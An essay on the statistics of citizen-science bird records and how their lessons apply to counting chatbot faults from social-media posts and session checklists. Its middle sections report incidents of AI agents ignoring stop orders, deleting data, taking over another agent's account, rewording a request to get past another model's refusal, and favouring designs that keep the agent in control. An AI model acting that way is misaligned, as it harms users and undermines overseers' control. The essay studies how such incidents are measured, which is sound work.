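A constant bias may do little harm to a study of change, but reporting habits can also change. *Unstructured citizen science data fail to detect long-term population declines* (Kamp, Oppel and colleagues, 2016) compared two sets of trends for 103 bird species in Denmark over 28 years. One set came from the country's standard bird count, in which volunteers return to the same points and use the same method. The other came from records birders entered online as they pleased.

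The two sets of trends tended to agree, but the online records showed fewer than half of the declines that the standard counts had found. The disagreement was greatest for the most abundant species. To test whether the online records missed declines because they often lacked numbers, Kamp and colleagues reduced the standard counts to lists of which species were present, but the gap remained. It also remained when they removed many of the incomplete lists from the online records.

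The comparison doesn't identify the cause, but a gradual change in habits could produce this result. Suppose birders once recorded a skylark on 30 percent of the outings when they noticed one, and now do so on 60 percent. If they now notice skylarks on half as many outings, the share of outings with a recorded skylark will be the same. Similarly, if a company halved the rate of a chatbot fault while users became twice as likely to post about it, the number of posts would stay the same.

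Unplanned records have worked better for estimating dates. *Challenges and benefits of using unstructured citizen science data* (Weisshaupt, Lehikoinen and colleagues, 2021) used ten years of casual records from the Finnish bird portal Tiira to work out when 115 species migrate. The records total 400,749,314 birds, including an unknown number reported by more than one person. For each species, the researchers divided the year into 73 five-day periods and estimated the dates by which 5, 50 and 95 percent of the birds had passed.

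They then compared the autumn midpoints for 43 species with 40 years of records from Hanko Bird Observatory, where staff and volunteers catch birds in nets and ring them. For 24 of the species, the two midpoints were no more than four days apart. Another 12 differed by 5 to 10 days and 7 by 11 to 28 days. Netting may partly explain the large differences. For example, thousands of wood pigeons pass Hanko, but only 135 had been netted, all but one of them juveniles.

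The method worked because it only had to show how sightings were distributed over the season. If birders report only a tenth of the starlings they see, but do so consistently all autumn, the midpoint of the season doesn't change. A burst of reporting in one week would shift it, and Weisshaupt and colleagues found that organized surveys and hunting seasons caused such bursts. They used local knowledge and other sources to correct about 10 percent of the species-region combinations. Posts about chatbots might be used to answer similar questions, such as which day a fault first appeared after an update, as long as nothing else had prompted people to post that week.

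### A range map for Sasquatch

A large collection can also produce a convincing result even when nearly every record in it is false. *Predicting the distribution of Sasquatch in western North America* (Lozier, Aniello and Hickerson, 2009) demonstrated this with reports of Sasquatch, or Bigfoot, the large ape-like creature that some people believe lives in the region's forests. Enthusiasts had collected the locations of hundreds of reported encounters and footprints in Washington, Oregon and California.

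Lozier and colleagues put these locations into Maxent, a standard program for mapping where a species could live. Maxent compares the climate at the recorded locations with that of the whole region and estimates which other places are similar. It produced a sensible-looking map of forested mountains. They also projected how the creature's range would shift as the climate warmed.

Lozier and colleagues then mapped the black bear in the same way. The Sasquatch and bear records did not differ significantly in climate, and they suspected that many of the Sasquatch reports were of bears. The reports therefore contained a real pattern, but it probably reflected where bears live and where people run into them. Maxent could not detect this because it takes the identity of each record as given.

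The same thing could happen with software that sorts chatbot posts into themes. If people wrote 10,000 posts accusing a chatbot app of listening through the phone's microphone, a program could group them by type of phone, time of day and what people had been talking about. The groups might be stable, but they would be just as stable if the app never listened and people were noticing coincidences.

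### Whether one rarity leads to more

Publicity affects how many people go looking. Birders call one version of this the Patagonia picnic table effect, after a roadside rest stop near Patagonia, Arizona. According to the story, birders came to see one rare bird there and found others, which brought more birders, who found still more.

Laney, Hallman and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with eBird data in *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery in the American birdwatching community*. Birders spent more effort at a site after someone reported a major rarity there, but the researchers found no good evidence that this led to the discovery of more rare birds.

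This result may not carry over to chatbots. Birders at a picnic site can't make a rare bird appear, but users who read about a strange reply can copy the prompt, rewrite it and regenerate the reply until they get a strange one. They may also go back through their own logs and find strange replies they had ignored. Publicity could therefore increase the number of distinct chatbot incidents reported, as well as posts about the famous one.

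### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The fullest attempt to turn public posts about chatbots into data is a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, of AI scheming reported on X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. Their count of 698 incidents also includes "scheming-related" behavior, which has to meet only half of that definition, so an agent that openly deletes files against instructions can qualify.

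The collection covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, read the posts that passed, including the text in screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9.

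| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The scale measures the strength of the evidence more than the seriousness of the act. A bare claim with no screenshot scores 2. Evidence that could equally show an ordinary error scores 3, and unusual behavior with incomplete evidence scores 4. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes scheming-related behavior more plausible than a mundane explanation, even if the evidence is partial or the act is minor. Claude had instructions to exclude or mark down hallucinations, justified refusals, complaints of political bias, jokes, and conversations in which the user had engineered the behavior, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly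 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more.

Deduplication reduced the 895 posts to 698 incidents. Software first grouped posts with similar summaries, which left 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and shared some wording. That left 690. Finally, the researchers inspected every group of three or more posts and corrected some mergers, which raised the total to 698. The paper describes this last step as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

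Of the 895 posts, 112 were about an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails from Summer Yue's inbox while ignoring her orders to stop. Without merging posts about the same event, this one event would have made up about one in eight of the incidents counted.

Some of the corrections look wrong, however. The software had grouped together five posts about Replit, a coding service, and the researchers split them into five incidents. According to the paper, two of the posts concern the same deletion of a company's database, two concern the same loss of a codebase, and one is a round-up of misbehavior by several products. The database deletion had also been in the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors would hardly change a total of 698, but they could slightly exaggerate the growth, because there are more old stories for people to retell each month.

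The collection is most useful as evidence that certain things happen outside laboratories. In one reported case, an agent that had lost its access to Discord, a chat service, took over another agent's account and kept posting. In another, Google's Gemini refused Claude Code's request to transcribe a YouTube video, then complied after Claude Code rewrote the request as a service for people with impaired hearing. If the transcripts are genuine and reasonably complete, one example of each behavior is enough to prove that it is possible.

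Other cases depend on what the AI wrote when its user confronted it. One agent had recommended a technical design that kept the agent in charge, and later admitted to a "control bias". Chatbots often agree with an accusation whether or not it is true, so such a confession adds little evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly warn about cases that rest mainly on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also accept that poor understanding of instructions could explain the most harmful incidents, including the destruction of a production system that held two and a half years of student submissions.

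### How well the scoring agreed with people

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers rated 52 posts on the same scale. Their agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

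The researchers then had nine language models rate each of the 52 posts three times and compared the results with a consensus score. This score was usually the average of the two reviewers' ratings, and the reviewers discussed posts on which they differed by more than two points. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the consensus, at 0.77, which the paper reports is higher than the agreement between humans.

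This suggests that Claude judged the posts about as well as another expert would, not better. An average of two ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. If the two reviewers were equally good and made independent errors, the variance of their average would be (1 + 0.70)/2 = 0.85 of a single reviewer's. A third reviewer of the same quality should then reach an agreement of about 2 × 0.70/(1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.76 with that average. The comparison may still slightly overstate Claude's ability, because the researchers chose the best of nine models on the same 52 posts they used to report its score.

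The more serious problem is that the incidents are rare. Only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to just one ordinary post in 400, roughly 460 of the 895 hits, about half, would be false. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low. Even if all 52 had been ordinary posts and Claude had rated every one correctly, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 5.6 percent.

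The 52 posts were also a deliberate mixture of examples of each behavior of interest and posts that the researchers thought contained none. Clear cases like these are easier to rate than doubtful ones. Investigating a random sample of 100 of the 895 posts would have been more informative, because it would have shown what share of the hits were false, to within about ten percentage points. Even if the raters had agreed perfectly, they could not have known from their ratings what happened before the screenshot, since they all saw the same picture.

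### The rise from 65 to 319

The result that drew the most attention was the growth in incidents, from 65 in the study's first 32 days to 319 in its last 32. People might simply have been posting more, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this growth with the number of posts in the same periods that passed the first screening and the number that mentioned AI together with a negative reaction, such as frustration.

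| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 10,000 screened posts | 21 | 60 | 2.9 times |
| Incidents per 10,000 negative posts | 4.3 | 16.6 | 3.9 times |

The other counts did not rise as fast as the incidents, so it is unlikely that X had merely become busier or that its users had grown more annoyed about AI in general. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The average rose from 2 incidents a day to 10, and according to the statistical tests, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is less than one in a billion. The tests assume that the days are independent, which isn't quite true, but the rise is far too large for that to matter much.

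However, none of this establishes that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. The number of incidents in the collection depends on four things:

incidents counted = *N* × *r* × *q* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of sessions in which such behavior could occur, *r* is the share of those sessions in which it does, *q* is the chance that the user notices it and posts about it, and *s* is the chance that the post contains enough evidence to score 5. The study observed only the product of the four, which grew by a factor of 4.9. If *N* tripled, *q* rose by half and *s* rose by a third, those changes alone would have multiplied the count by 6, so *r* must have fallen by almost a fifth, meaning the systems were behaving better. If *N* rose by half and *q* and *s* stayed the same, *r* more than tripled.

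Use of agents almost certainly grew. According to the paper, OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and the first window closed on 12 November, so OpenClaw could have contributed few incidents to that window, if any. By the last window, it accounted for some of the best-known cases. Agents also have more opportunities to delete files or ignore a restriction than a chatbot that only answers questions. A move from chatbots to agents would barely change the comparison counts, because most complaints about AI have nothing to do with agents. Monthly counts of agent sessions would have been a much better denominator, but only the companies have them.

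The effect of publicity is harder to measure. Deduplication merged 112 posts about Summer Yue's inbox into one incident, but it could not remove an unrelated person's post about a different inbox, even if that person posted only because of her story. A surge of interest in runaway agents would raise *q* for the behavior the study was counting without changing the amount of general complaint about AI.

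The evidence that people attach could also have improved. Suppose 400 people a month post about an agent that disobeyed them. The study would count 80 incidents if 20 percent included a readable log, and 320 if 80 percent did, with no other change. Logs are easy to attach for coding agents, which usually leave a written record of each command. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, which could be due to worse behavior or better screenshots.

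Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all of these possibilities. They write that their method can't reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme, and that a real estimate would need a denominator. They also note that X has many technology professionals among its users, that developers may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts from work, and that many people who see something odd may not report it. From this they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. That is reasonable for the number of incidents, since nobody thinks they are all posted on X. But it doesn't help establish the trend, which depends on whether the unreported share changed.

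### The counts for June and July 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs this monitoring continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a recent case in which an OpenClaw agent used by a gym member in Australia removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologized but could not put the other person back on the list.

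The 306 incidents in July come to 9.9 a day, and the 319 in the last window of the original study, in February and March, came to 10.0 a day. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, the two rates were about the same. News coverage stressed that the number had nearly doubled in a month, and The News International ran the headline *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

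June seems to have been unusually quiet. Sina gives a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026, or 1,200 without June and July. Some of those 1,200 may date from August, since the Observatory reported at the end of that month, so January to May averaged at most 240 a month. July was at least a quarter above that average, and it looks like a doubling partly because June was so low. The Observatory may have changed its method since March, and choosing different dates could still produce a record. These figures do not suggest that the winter's steep growth continued through the spring.

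July also brought unusual publicity. News broke that month that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a software repository, during a test. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian report, presents the attack as part of the background to the new figures and cautions that the data are partial. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, and developers are also the people most likely to follow such news. After reading about rogue agents, they may have looked harder at their own.

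The coverage itself had a duplication problem. Știrile ProTV and The News International both credit findings that the Observatory gave to the Guardian, so they are a single source for the July figure. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* classified the story, which reported a count of incidents, as an AI incident itself, with an explanation labeled as AI-generated.

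### Reddit posts about seven chatbots

Researchers have also used large collections to compare chatbots. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, gathered Reddit discussions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen from the end of November 2022 to the start of June 2025. They searched 51 forums, including 7 devoted to particular chatbots and 20 busy general ones, and collected 28,058 top-ranking posts with 348,231 comments. Removing duplicates, posts that named none of the chatbots, and comments of ten words or fewer left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments.

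The language model GPT-4.1-mini then assigned each problem to one of seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risks. Its categories matched those chosen by people for 87 percent of 200 hand-coded entries. This test is larger than the one on X, but sorting complaints into seven categories is also easier than finding the one post in 200 that contains good evidence of scheming.

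Users complained most often about failures of accuracy and reliability. Each product also had what the paper calls a "risk fingerprint". Users associated GPT more with safety and fairness problems, Gemini with privacy, and Claude with security.

These fingerprints describe discussions, so they don't show how the models themselves differ. If many of Claude's users on Reddit are programmers, they will talk about security more than people who use a chatbot to plan meals, even if both chatbots are equally secure. Google, which makes Gemini, also runs the email and phone software that many people use, and this could make Gemini's users think of privacy sooner. To separate the effects of a chatbot from those of its users, researchers would have to compare people who do the same tasks with different chatbots.

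Using top-ranking posts adds another layer of selection, because Reddit users vote on which posts rise. A post about a frightening privacy lapse can collect thousands of votes and hundreds of comments, all of which become potential data. The filter on short comments sensibly removes replies such as "lol", but it also removes "same thing happened to me", which would be among the more useful comments for finding out how many people a fault had affected.

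### Faults that spread well

Dai and colleagues argue that social media can reveal only problems that are "amenable to virality". Their main example is the flattering version of GPT-4o. The flattery seemed to affect everybody, so any user could easily produce an example and contribute it. Some people posted the chatbot's approval of a flat Earth. Others set out to provoke it with prompts that nobody would use in earnest. Those exchanges suited social media but were weak evidence of how the chatbot treated ordinary requests.

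They also point out that research on user reports has the same weakness. Shen, DeVos and colleagues based their description of how everyday users audit algorithms on cases that were already high-profile on social media. Studies of well-known successes can't show how often users reported a problem and were ignored.

The X study suggests that a fault doesn't always have to go viral to enter a collection of this kind. Apart from nine widely repeated stories, the 689 incidents came from 734 posts, so nearly all of them came from one post each. A keyword search can find a post that almost nobody has read, but a fault does have to go viral if researchers start from the top of Reddit or from the news.

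People post about an AI incident only if they notice it and think it is worth posting. A developer whose agent wipes a disk will probably recognize what happened and have a log of it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule and gets last year's threshold may never find out, and would have little evidence to post if they did. Errors that go unnoticed won't appear in a search of X, even one that covers millions of posts.

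## Complete checklists with recorded effort

People rarely post about chatbot sessions in which nothing happened, but birders do submit uneventful outings to eBird. They can describe the outing on the form as well as list the birds, which lets analysts treat a species' absence from the list as evidence.

### How a birder fills in a checklist

Suppose a birder walks through a park on a Saturday morning. She first marks the place on a map and enters the date. Each checklist covers one location and one day, so she would start a new one for a second park.

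She then chooses a protocol, eBird's word for the way she was birding. eBird's *What is a protocol, and which do I choose?* describes four main ones.

| Protocol | When to use it | Can the list be complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Birding was the main purpose, and the birder stayed within about 30 m of the starting point | Yes |
| Traveling | Birding was the main purpose, and the birder went farther than that | Yes |
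| Historical | Birding was the main purpose, but the start time, duration or distance is unknown | Yes, but with gaps in the effort |
| Incidental | The birder was mainly doing something else, such as driving or gardening | No |

For a walk, observers record the start time, duration, distance and number of people. Only new ground counts as distance. If an observer follows a path for 0.45 km, goes round a 0.3 km loop and returns by the same path, she has walked 1.2 km but records only 0.75 km. People who stay together keep one list and share it afterwards.

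Next, she records the birds. The eBird website shows the species expected at that place and time of year. She types a number beside each one she found, or an X if she didn't count. She doesn't type zeros. Before she can submit the list, she has to answer yes or no when the form asks whether it includes every bird she could identify.

Answering yes means she did not knowingly leave out any wild species she detected and identified. She may still have missed half the birds in the park. eBird's *What does 'birding was your primary purpose' mean?* describes detecting every bird as "pretty much impossible". The right answer is no if she lists only the highlights, skips pigeons because they don't interest her, or reports the birds she saw but not those she recognized by ear.

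A beginner's short list can therefore be complete. Suppose he knows fifteen species, finds six of them and hears a song he can't place. He can leave the song out, or enter it as an unidentified warbler, and still mark the list complete. eBird tells beginners that such lists are valuable data. The lack of a Wood Thrush on his list is weak evidence that none was there, since he may not know its song. Analysts can adjust for differences in skill, but they have no good way to adjust for an expert who lists sixty species and leaves out the ones she found dull.

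The system depends on birders to answer honestly. Cormier (2017) explained on an eBird discussion list that when someone marks a clearly incomplete list as complete, reviewers ask the observer to correct it and invalidate the list if they get no reply. But at that time, a reviewer checking a rare bird could not see in the queue whether the observer had marked the list as complete. If the list had only common birds, someone would find the mistake only by chance.

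### How a missing species becomes a zero

eBird releases its data in two files. One has a row for each sighting of a species, and the other has a row for each checklist. To find the non-detections of Wood Thrush, an analyst takes each complete checklist in the second file and looks for a matching thrush record in the first. A checklist without a match gets a zero. eBird's guide for analysts calls this "zero-filling" and warns that both files must go through exactly the same filters beforehand.

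The guide illustrates the benefit with ten detections of one species. If the detections came from 50 checklists, the species was on 20 percent of them and is fairly common. If they came from 250 checklists, the figure is 4 percent, and if they came from 1,000, it is 1 percent and the species is rare. Someone who had only the ten detections could not tell which case applied.

Zero-filling goes wrong when people leave out species they found. Suppose 1,000 birders make one outing each and 600 of them find pigeons, but half of the 1,000 never list pigeons. The database will contain about 300 pigeon records, and an analyst who fills in the rest with zeros will conclude that birders find pigeons on 30 percent of outings instead of 60. If the 500 who skip pigeons mark their lists as incomplete, the analyst can drop those lists. That leaves about 300 records on 500 lists, or the correct 60 percent.

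Even an accurate checklist that omits a species may be weak evidence that the species is absent. The chuck-will's-widow, for example, is camouflaged and active at night, when its loud call makes it easy to detect. A complete list from midday without one is almost no evidence that the bird is absent. A complete list without one from the same wood after dark is much better evidence, but an analyst can distinguish the two only if the birder entered a start time.

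### How analysts use effort

Analysts usually begin by discarding checklists that are very different from the rest. The guide suggests keeping only stationary and traveling lists from outings of at most 6 hours and 10 km, with no more than 10 people. The Wood Thrush list from Macon would be excluded because its party had 11 people. More than 95 percent of Georgia's traveling lists are shorter than 10 km, but a few are as long as 80 km. Each of these long trips is represented by a single point on the map, though it may have passed through several habitats.

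The right limits on effort depend on the research question. In *Citizen science reveals waterfowl responses to extreme winter weather*, Masto, Robinson and colleagues (2022) studied how far seven species of ducks and geese shifted during severe cold. They accepted complete traveling lists only if the observers had covered less than 5 km, and excluded any outing longer than 5 hours.

The next step is to thin out the checklists from places and dates that have too many. The Georgia checklists cluster around Atlanta, where many of the state's birders live. An analyst can divide the state into cells of equal area and sample a set number of checklists from each, so that Atlanta's parks don't dominate the result. Dates need similar treatment because birders go out more on weekends and during spring migration, and eBird has many more users than it used to.

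The remaining checklists still differ in effort, since a ten-minute list and a five-hour list would both pass the filter. Analysts therefore include start time, duration, distance and number of people as variables in a statistical model, which estimates how the chance of recording a thrush changes with each. They can then compare places by setting these variables to the same values everywhere. Without this step, a county where people start early could appear to have more thrushes, because Wood Thrushes are easiest to detect early in the morning.

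### Which steps help most

In *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data*, Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues (2021) measured what each step adds. They used eBird data from the 2018 breeding season on the coastal plain of the southeastern United States to predict how often birders would encounter two species, the Wood Thrush and the chuck-will's-widow. They built seven models for each species. The first two used deliberately poorer data than eBird provides, and the last four used increasingly refined data.

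| Model | Data |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detections only |
| 2 | Incomplete checklists only |
| 3 | All checklists, as submitted |
| 4 | Complete checklists only |
| 5 | As 4, with crowded places thinned |
| 6 | As 5, without outings of unusual effort |
| 7 | As 6, with effort entered as variables |

They fitted each model 25 times, using a random three-quarters of the data each time. They then compared the predictions with eBird checklists from 2017 and with counts from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which observers make three-minute counts at stops along set routes.

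Model 7 performed best for both species. Using complete checklists helped most for the Wood Thrush, with models 1 and 2 doing substantially worse than the others and models 3 to 6 performing about equally well. Including effort as variables helped most for the chuck-will's-widow, as expected for a bird whose detection depends so much on the time of day. Thinning data from heavily sampled places made little difference for either species, but Johnston and colleagues expect it to matter more elsewhere because their region had ample data and good coverage.

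In the thrush comparison, model 3 included the incomplete lists and did about as well as model 4, which left them out. This suggests that adding some incomplete lists to a mostly complete collection does little harm, but a collection with no complete lists is much less useful. Model 2 also had fewer checklists to learn from than model 3, because most eBird checklists are complete, and this may explain part of the gap between them. Model 1 differed in software as well as data, since it ran on Maxent, the program used to make the Sasquatch map.

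Johnston and colleagues also tried occupancy models, which use repeated visits to one site to separate the chance that a species is there from the chance that a birder detects it. If a thrush turns up on two visits out of five in the same fortnight, it was probably present throughout, and the other three visits indicate how often birders miss it. If the chance of detecting a thrush that is present is 40 percent per visit, the chance of detecting it at least once in five visits is about 92 percent (1 − 0.6^5). These models were less affected by the lack of complete checklists, although the test of them was weaker.

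None of these steps removes false positives. A birder who mistakes another thrush for a Wood Thrush can submit a complete list with accurate effort details, and eBird's data lack the information needed to estimate how often this happens.

### Declines in 495 species

The largest recent result from this approach is in *North American bird declines are greatest where species are most abundant* (Johnston, Rodewald and colleagues, *Science*, May 2025). The paper used 36 million eBird checklists from 2007 to 2021 to estimate population trends for 495 species that breed in North America, Central America and the Caribbean, with a separate trend for each 27 by 27 km square of a species' range.

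Birders' behavior changed over those 14 years, which made changes in bird populations harder to measure. If the average outing became shorter, for example, most species would appear on fewer lists even if their numbers stayed the same. Johnston and colleagues used a machine-learning model designed to separate changes in bird populations from changes in where people went, how long they searched and how efficiently they found birds. They also ran simulations to test how reliably the model could detect a trend for each species, and dropped 78 of the 573 species because their trends did not seem reliable enough.

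They found that 75 percent of the species were declining overall, 65 percent by a statistically significant amount. But 97 percent were increasing in some parts of their range and declining in others. For 83 percent of species, local trends were worse where the species was more abundant, and this relationship was significant for 73 percent. The pattern was most common among grassland birds, where it held for 96 percent of species.

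That pattern could have been an artifact. If birders happened to record unusually many birds at a site in the early years, the site would seem both rich in birds and in decline. Alison Johnston told All About Birds, a website of the Cornell Lab, that the team doubted the result at first, then ruled out the other explanations it could think of. The simulations support this, but they can't test for a change in birders' habits that nobody thought to simulate.

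In Denmark, by contrast, casual online records missed most of the declines, even with many of the incomplete lists left out. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why one succeeded, but anyone planning to track chatbot faults over time should probably collect effort details as well as complete lists.

### What a chatbot session checklist would record

A session checklist for chatbots could follow the same plan. The table shows one possible form, with invented entries. The API in the table is a company's channel for programs to send requests without going through the consumer app.

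| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date and start time | 6 October 2026, 19:40 |
| Product or API | Phone app, free plan |
| Model and version | The name on the screen, or "not shown" |
| Settings | Web search on, custom instructions off |
| Memory | On |
| Purpose | Ordinary use: planning meals |
| Turns | 9 |
| Retries | 2 regenerated answers, 1 edited message |
| Changed language unasked | No |
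| Claimed to have done something it had not done | Yes, at turn 4 |
| Cited a source that does not exist | Not checked |
| Looked for every behavior above, throughout the session | No |

The list of behaviors has to be short and fixed. Birders can report "every species" because ornithologists have agreed on a list of species, but nobody has a list of everything a chatbot might do. A user who promises to report anything strange has to decide for herself what counts as strange. It is much easier to promise to look for three defined behaviors. The first might read: "The chatbot wrote at least one full sentence in a language that I had not used or asked for in this conversation or my settings." Two people with the same transcript would usually agree on whether this had happened.

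For some behaviors, a checklist needs "not checked" as an option alongside "yes" and "no." Nearly everyone would notice an unexpected switch to Spanish, so a "no" is strong evidence that it didn't happen. But a false citation looks real until somebody searches for it. A "no" from a user who didn't search would be close to worthless, like a birder's report of no chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird, after listening at midday. If the user can choose "not checked" for citations, an analyst can leave her session out of the denominator for that behavior and still use it for language switching.

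People should also decide whether to record a session before they know how it will go. Suppose a user has 100 sessions and a fault occurs in 5 of them. If he fills in a checklist for all 5 but remembers to do so for only 15 of the other 95, the fault will appear in 25 percent of his checklists. Even if every checklist is accurate and complete, the estimate will be five times the true rate.

eBird has a small version of this problem. It suggests that someone who notices a Golden Eagle overhead while doing something else could stop and bird for five minutes, which turns an incidental record into a stationary count. That adds useful information about the other birds present. But if the eagle also goes on the list, that list exists only because of the eagle, and a large number of such lists would make eagles look too common. Chatbot users would be much more prone to this, because the whole conversation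 is still on the screen when they decide whether to report it.

The purpose field separates ordinary use from attempts to provoke a fault. eBird has a separate protocol for birds caught in nets, because nets detect birds at a very different rate from people on a walk. For a similar reason, it does not accept sightings from remote cameras. Deliberate tests of a chatbot are worth collecting, but combining them with ordinary use, such as meal planning, would give a fault rate that describes neither.

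The number of retries also matters. If each answer has a 2 percent chance of switching language, a user who generates 40 versions has a 55 percent chance of seeing at least one switch.

### Student reports from the MonitrLLM pilot

The MonitrLLM pilot is the nearest thing to a session checklist described so far. Ojewale and colleagues asked 26 students to use ChatGPT as usual and report interactions they thought were worth reflecting on, whether good or bad. They encouraged the students to submit at least one report a day.

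The data therefore include ordinary sessions, but not in proportion to how often they occurred. The 206 reports come to about eight per student over the two weeks, or slightly more than one every two days. On days without a report, a student may not have used ChatGPT, may have found nothing worth reporting or may have forgotten. An eBird analyst also can't tell why a birder submitted nothing, but can treat each complete list as a full account of an outing. The students chose which sessions to report, so the 23 percent failure rate applies only to the sessions they chose.

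The pilot also has no data on users of other chatbots or people outside this group of students. It lacks private conversations because the researchers told students not to submit them.

Length is harder to interpret for chatbot conversations than for bird searches, because a failure can make a conversation longer. Students reported failure in 30 percent of conversations with follow-up prompts, compared with 12 percent of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user turns, and successful ones averaged 3.1. A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, just as a longer search gives a birder more chances to detect a bird. But a student may also keep prompting because the chatbot has already failed, for example by writing code that doesn't work. One participant wrote that a coding session "felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting".

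Users may spend extra turns trying to repair the damage a behavior caused, so an analyst who treats turns like minutes spent observing in a park could partly cancel out the effect being studied. The sample form records the turn at which the behavior first appeared, which lets the analyst count only the turns up to that point.

Two researchers coded every conversation in the pilot, but they recorded a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that the student's goal had not been met. They found factual errors in just 7 conversations and regard this as a lower bound, since students may have missed others. A "not checked" option would have let them distinguish students who had verified an answer from those who had merely liked it.

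Ojewale and colleagues propose adding a mode that automatically captures a random fraction of conversations. This sample would include ordinary sessions in their true proportion, so researchers could compare its failure rate with the rate among voluntary reports. They would still have to ask users how the sampled conversations went.

### Public collections and donated logs

Public collections of whole conversations are much larger. WildChat has about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million with more than 25 models. WildChat offered free use of a chatbot to people who agreed to have their conversations kept. The collection includes ordinary sessions as well as odd ones, because nobody had to decide which were interesting. A researcher can count the conversations with unrequested changes of language and divide by the total to get a rate.

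The result would describe only the people who used WildChat's page, which likely underrepresents people who wanted privacy or already had an account with a chatbot app. The page also accessed the models through an API, so WildChat's rates, like the results of the mental-health audit, may not hold for the consumer app.

ShareLM instead uses a browser plugin that lets people review their own chatbot conversations before contributing them. This brings in people who use ordinary products, but contributors can again choose what to share. Someone who removes an embarrassing conversation may be removing one of the few in which the chatbot behaved badly.

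Ojewale and colleagues point out that large collections like these usually lack the user's purpose and verdict. Without that information, a reader can still see a change of language in the text, but may not be able to tell that sensible-looking advice failed, because the evidence may be entirely outside the conversation.

People who believe a chatbot harmed them can also donate their logs. A log that covers several months could show whether a user's strange belief came before or after the chatbot's encouragement, and how the chatbot responded when the user expressed doubt. No set of single-session checklists could provide this much detail. Researchers can also calculate rates within a log, such as the share of replies that praised the user.

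But they can't use such logs to estimate how many users come to harm, because the logs were selected for harm. They also can't assume that a behavior found in every log caused the harm. Suppose twenty people donate conversations they blame for a delusion, and the chatbot calls the user's ideas brilliant in every one. If it does the same in 19 out of 20 equally long conversations with unharmed users, the praise does little to explain why only some users were affected. Researchers would need logs from unharmed users to make this comparison, and those users have less reason to volunteer.

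Some harmed people would also be missing. They may have deleted their conversations, be too ill or ashamed to take part, or never have connected the harm with the chatbot. A donor's log includes ordinary sessions if the donor hands over the whole account history, but not if the donor picks out the worst conversations.

### Burden and privacy

A form with a dozen fields is too much to fill in after every conversation. eBird's phone app reduces this kind of work for birders by using a GPS track to enter the protocol, duration and distance. A browser extension could similarly record the time, the model's displayed name, and the number of turns and retries in a chatbot conversation. The user would only have to enter the purpose of the conversation and answer the questions about the chatbot's behavior.

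Requiring less work should also attract a less unusual group of contributors. Ojewale and colleagues warn that when contributing takes much effort, those who still contribute tend to have particular motives, and the data reflect those motives. They put their form in the browser for that reason.

Sampling would reduce the work further. The software could randomly select one in ten sessions as they begin, then ask the user about each selected session when it ends. Someone with ten sessions a day would fill in about one form a day. The sample would miss most occurrences of a rare fault, but users could still report those separately, as birders do with incidental sightings, provided analysts excluded these reports from the estimated rate.

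A session checklist is much better for privacy because it need not include any of the conversation. A user can report that a chatbot falsely claimed to have sent an email without revealing who the email was for. But nobody else can check the user's report. As a compromise, users could keep the transcript on their own device for a month or so and share the relevant passage if asked. They might have to remove details about other people first, since a friend whose illness comes up in a conversation never agreed to take part.

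Whole transcripts need more protection. MonitrLLM identified participants by a random code instead of an account, collected only what they chose to submit and let them delete any report at any time. Participants were also instructed to leave out sensitive conversations. These protections were reasonable for students, but they would also make the method poor at finding faults that arise when people talk about their health or relationships.

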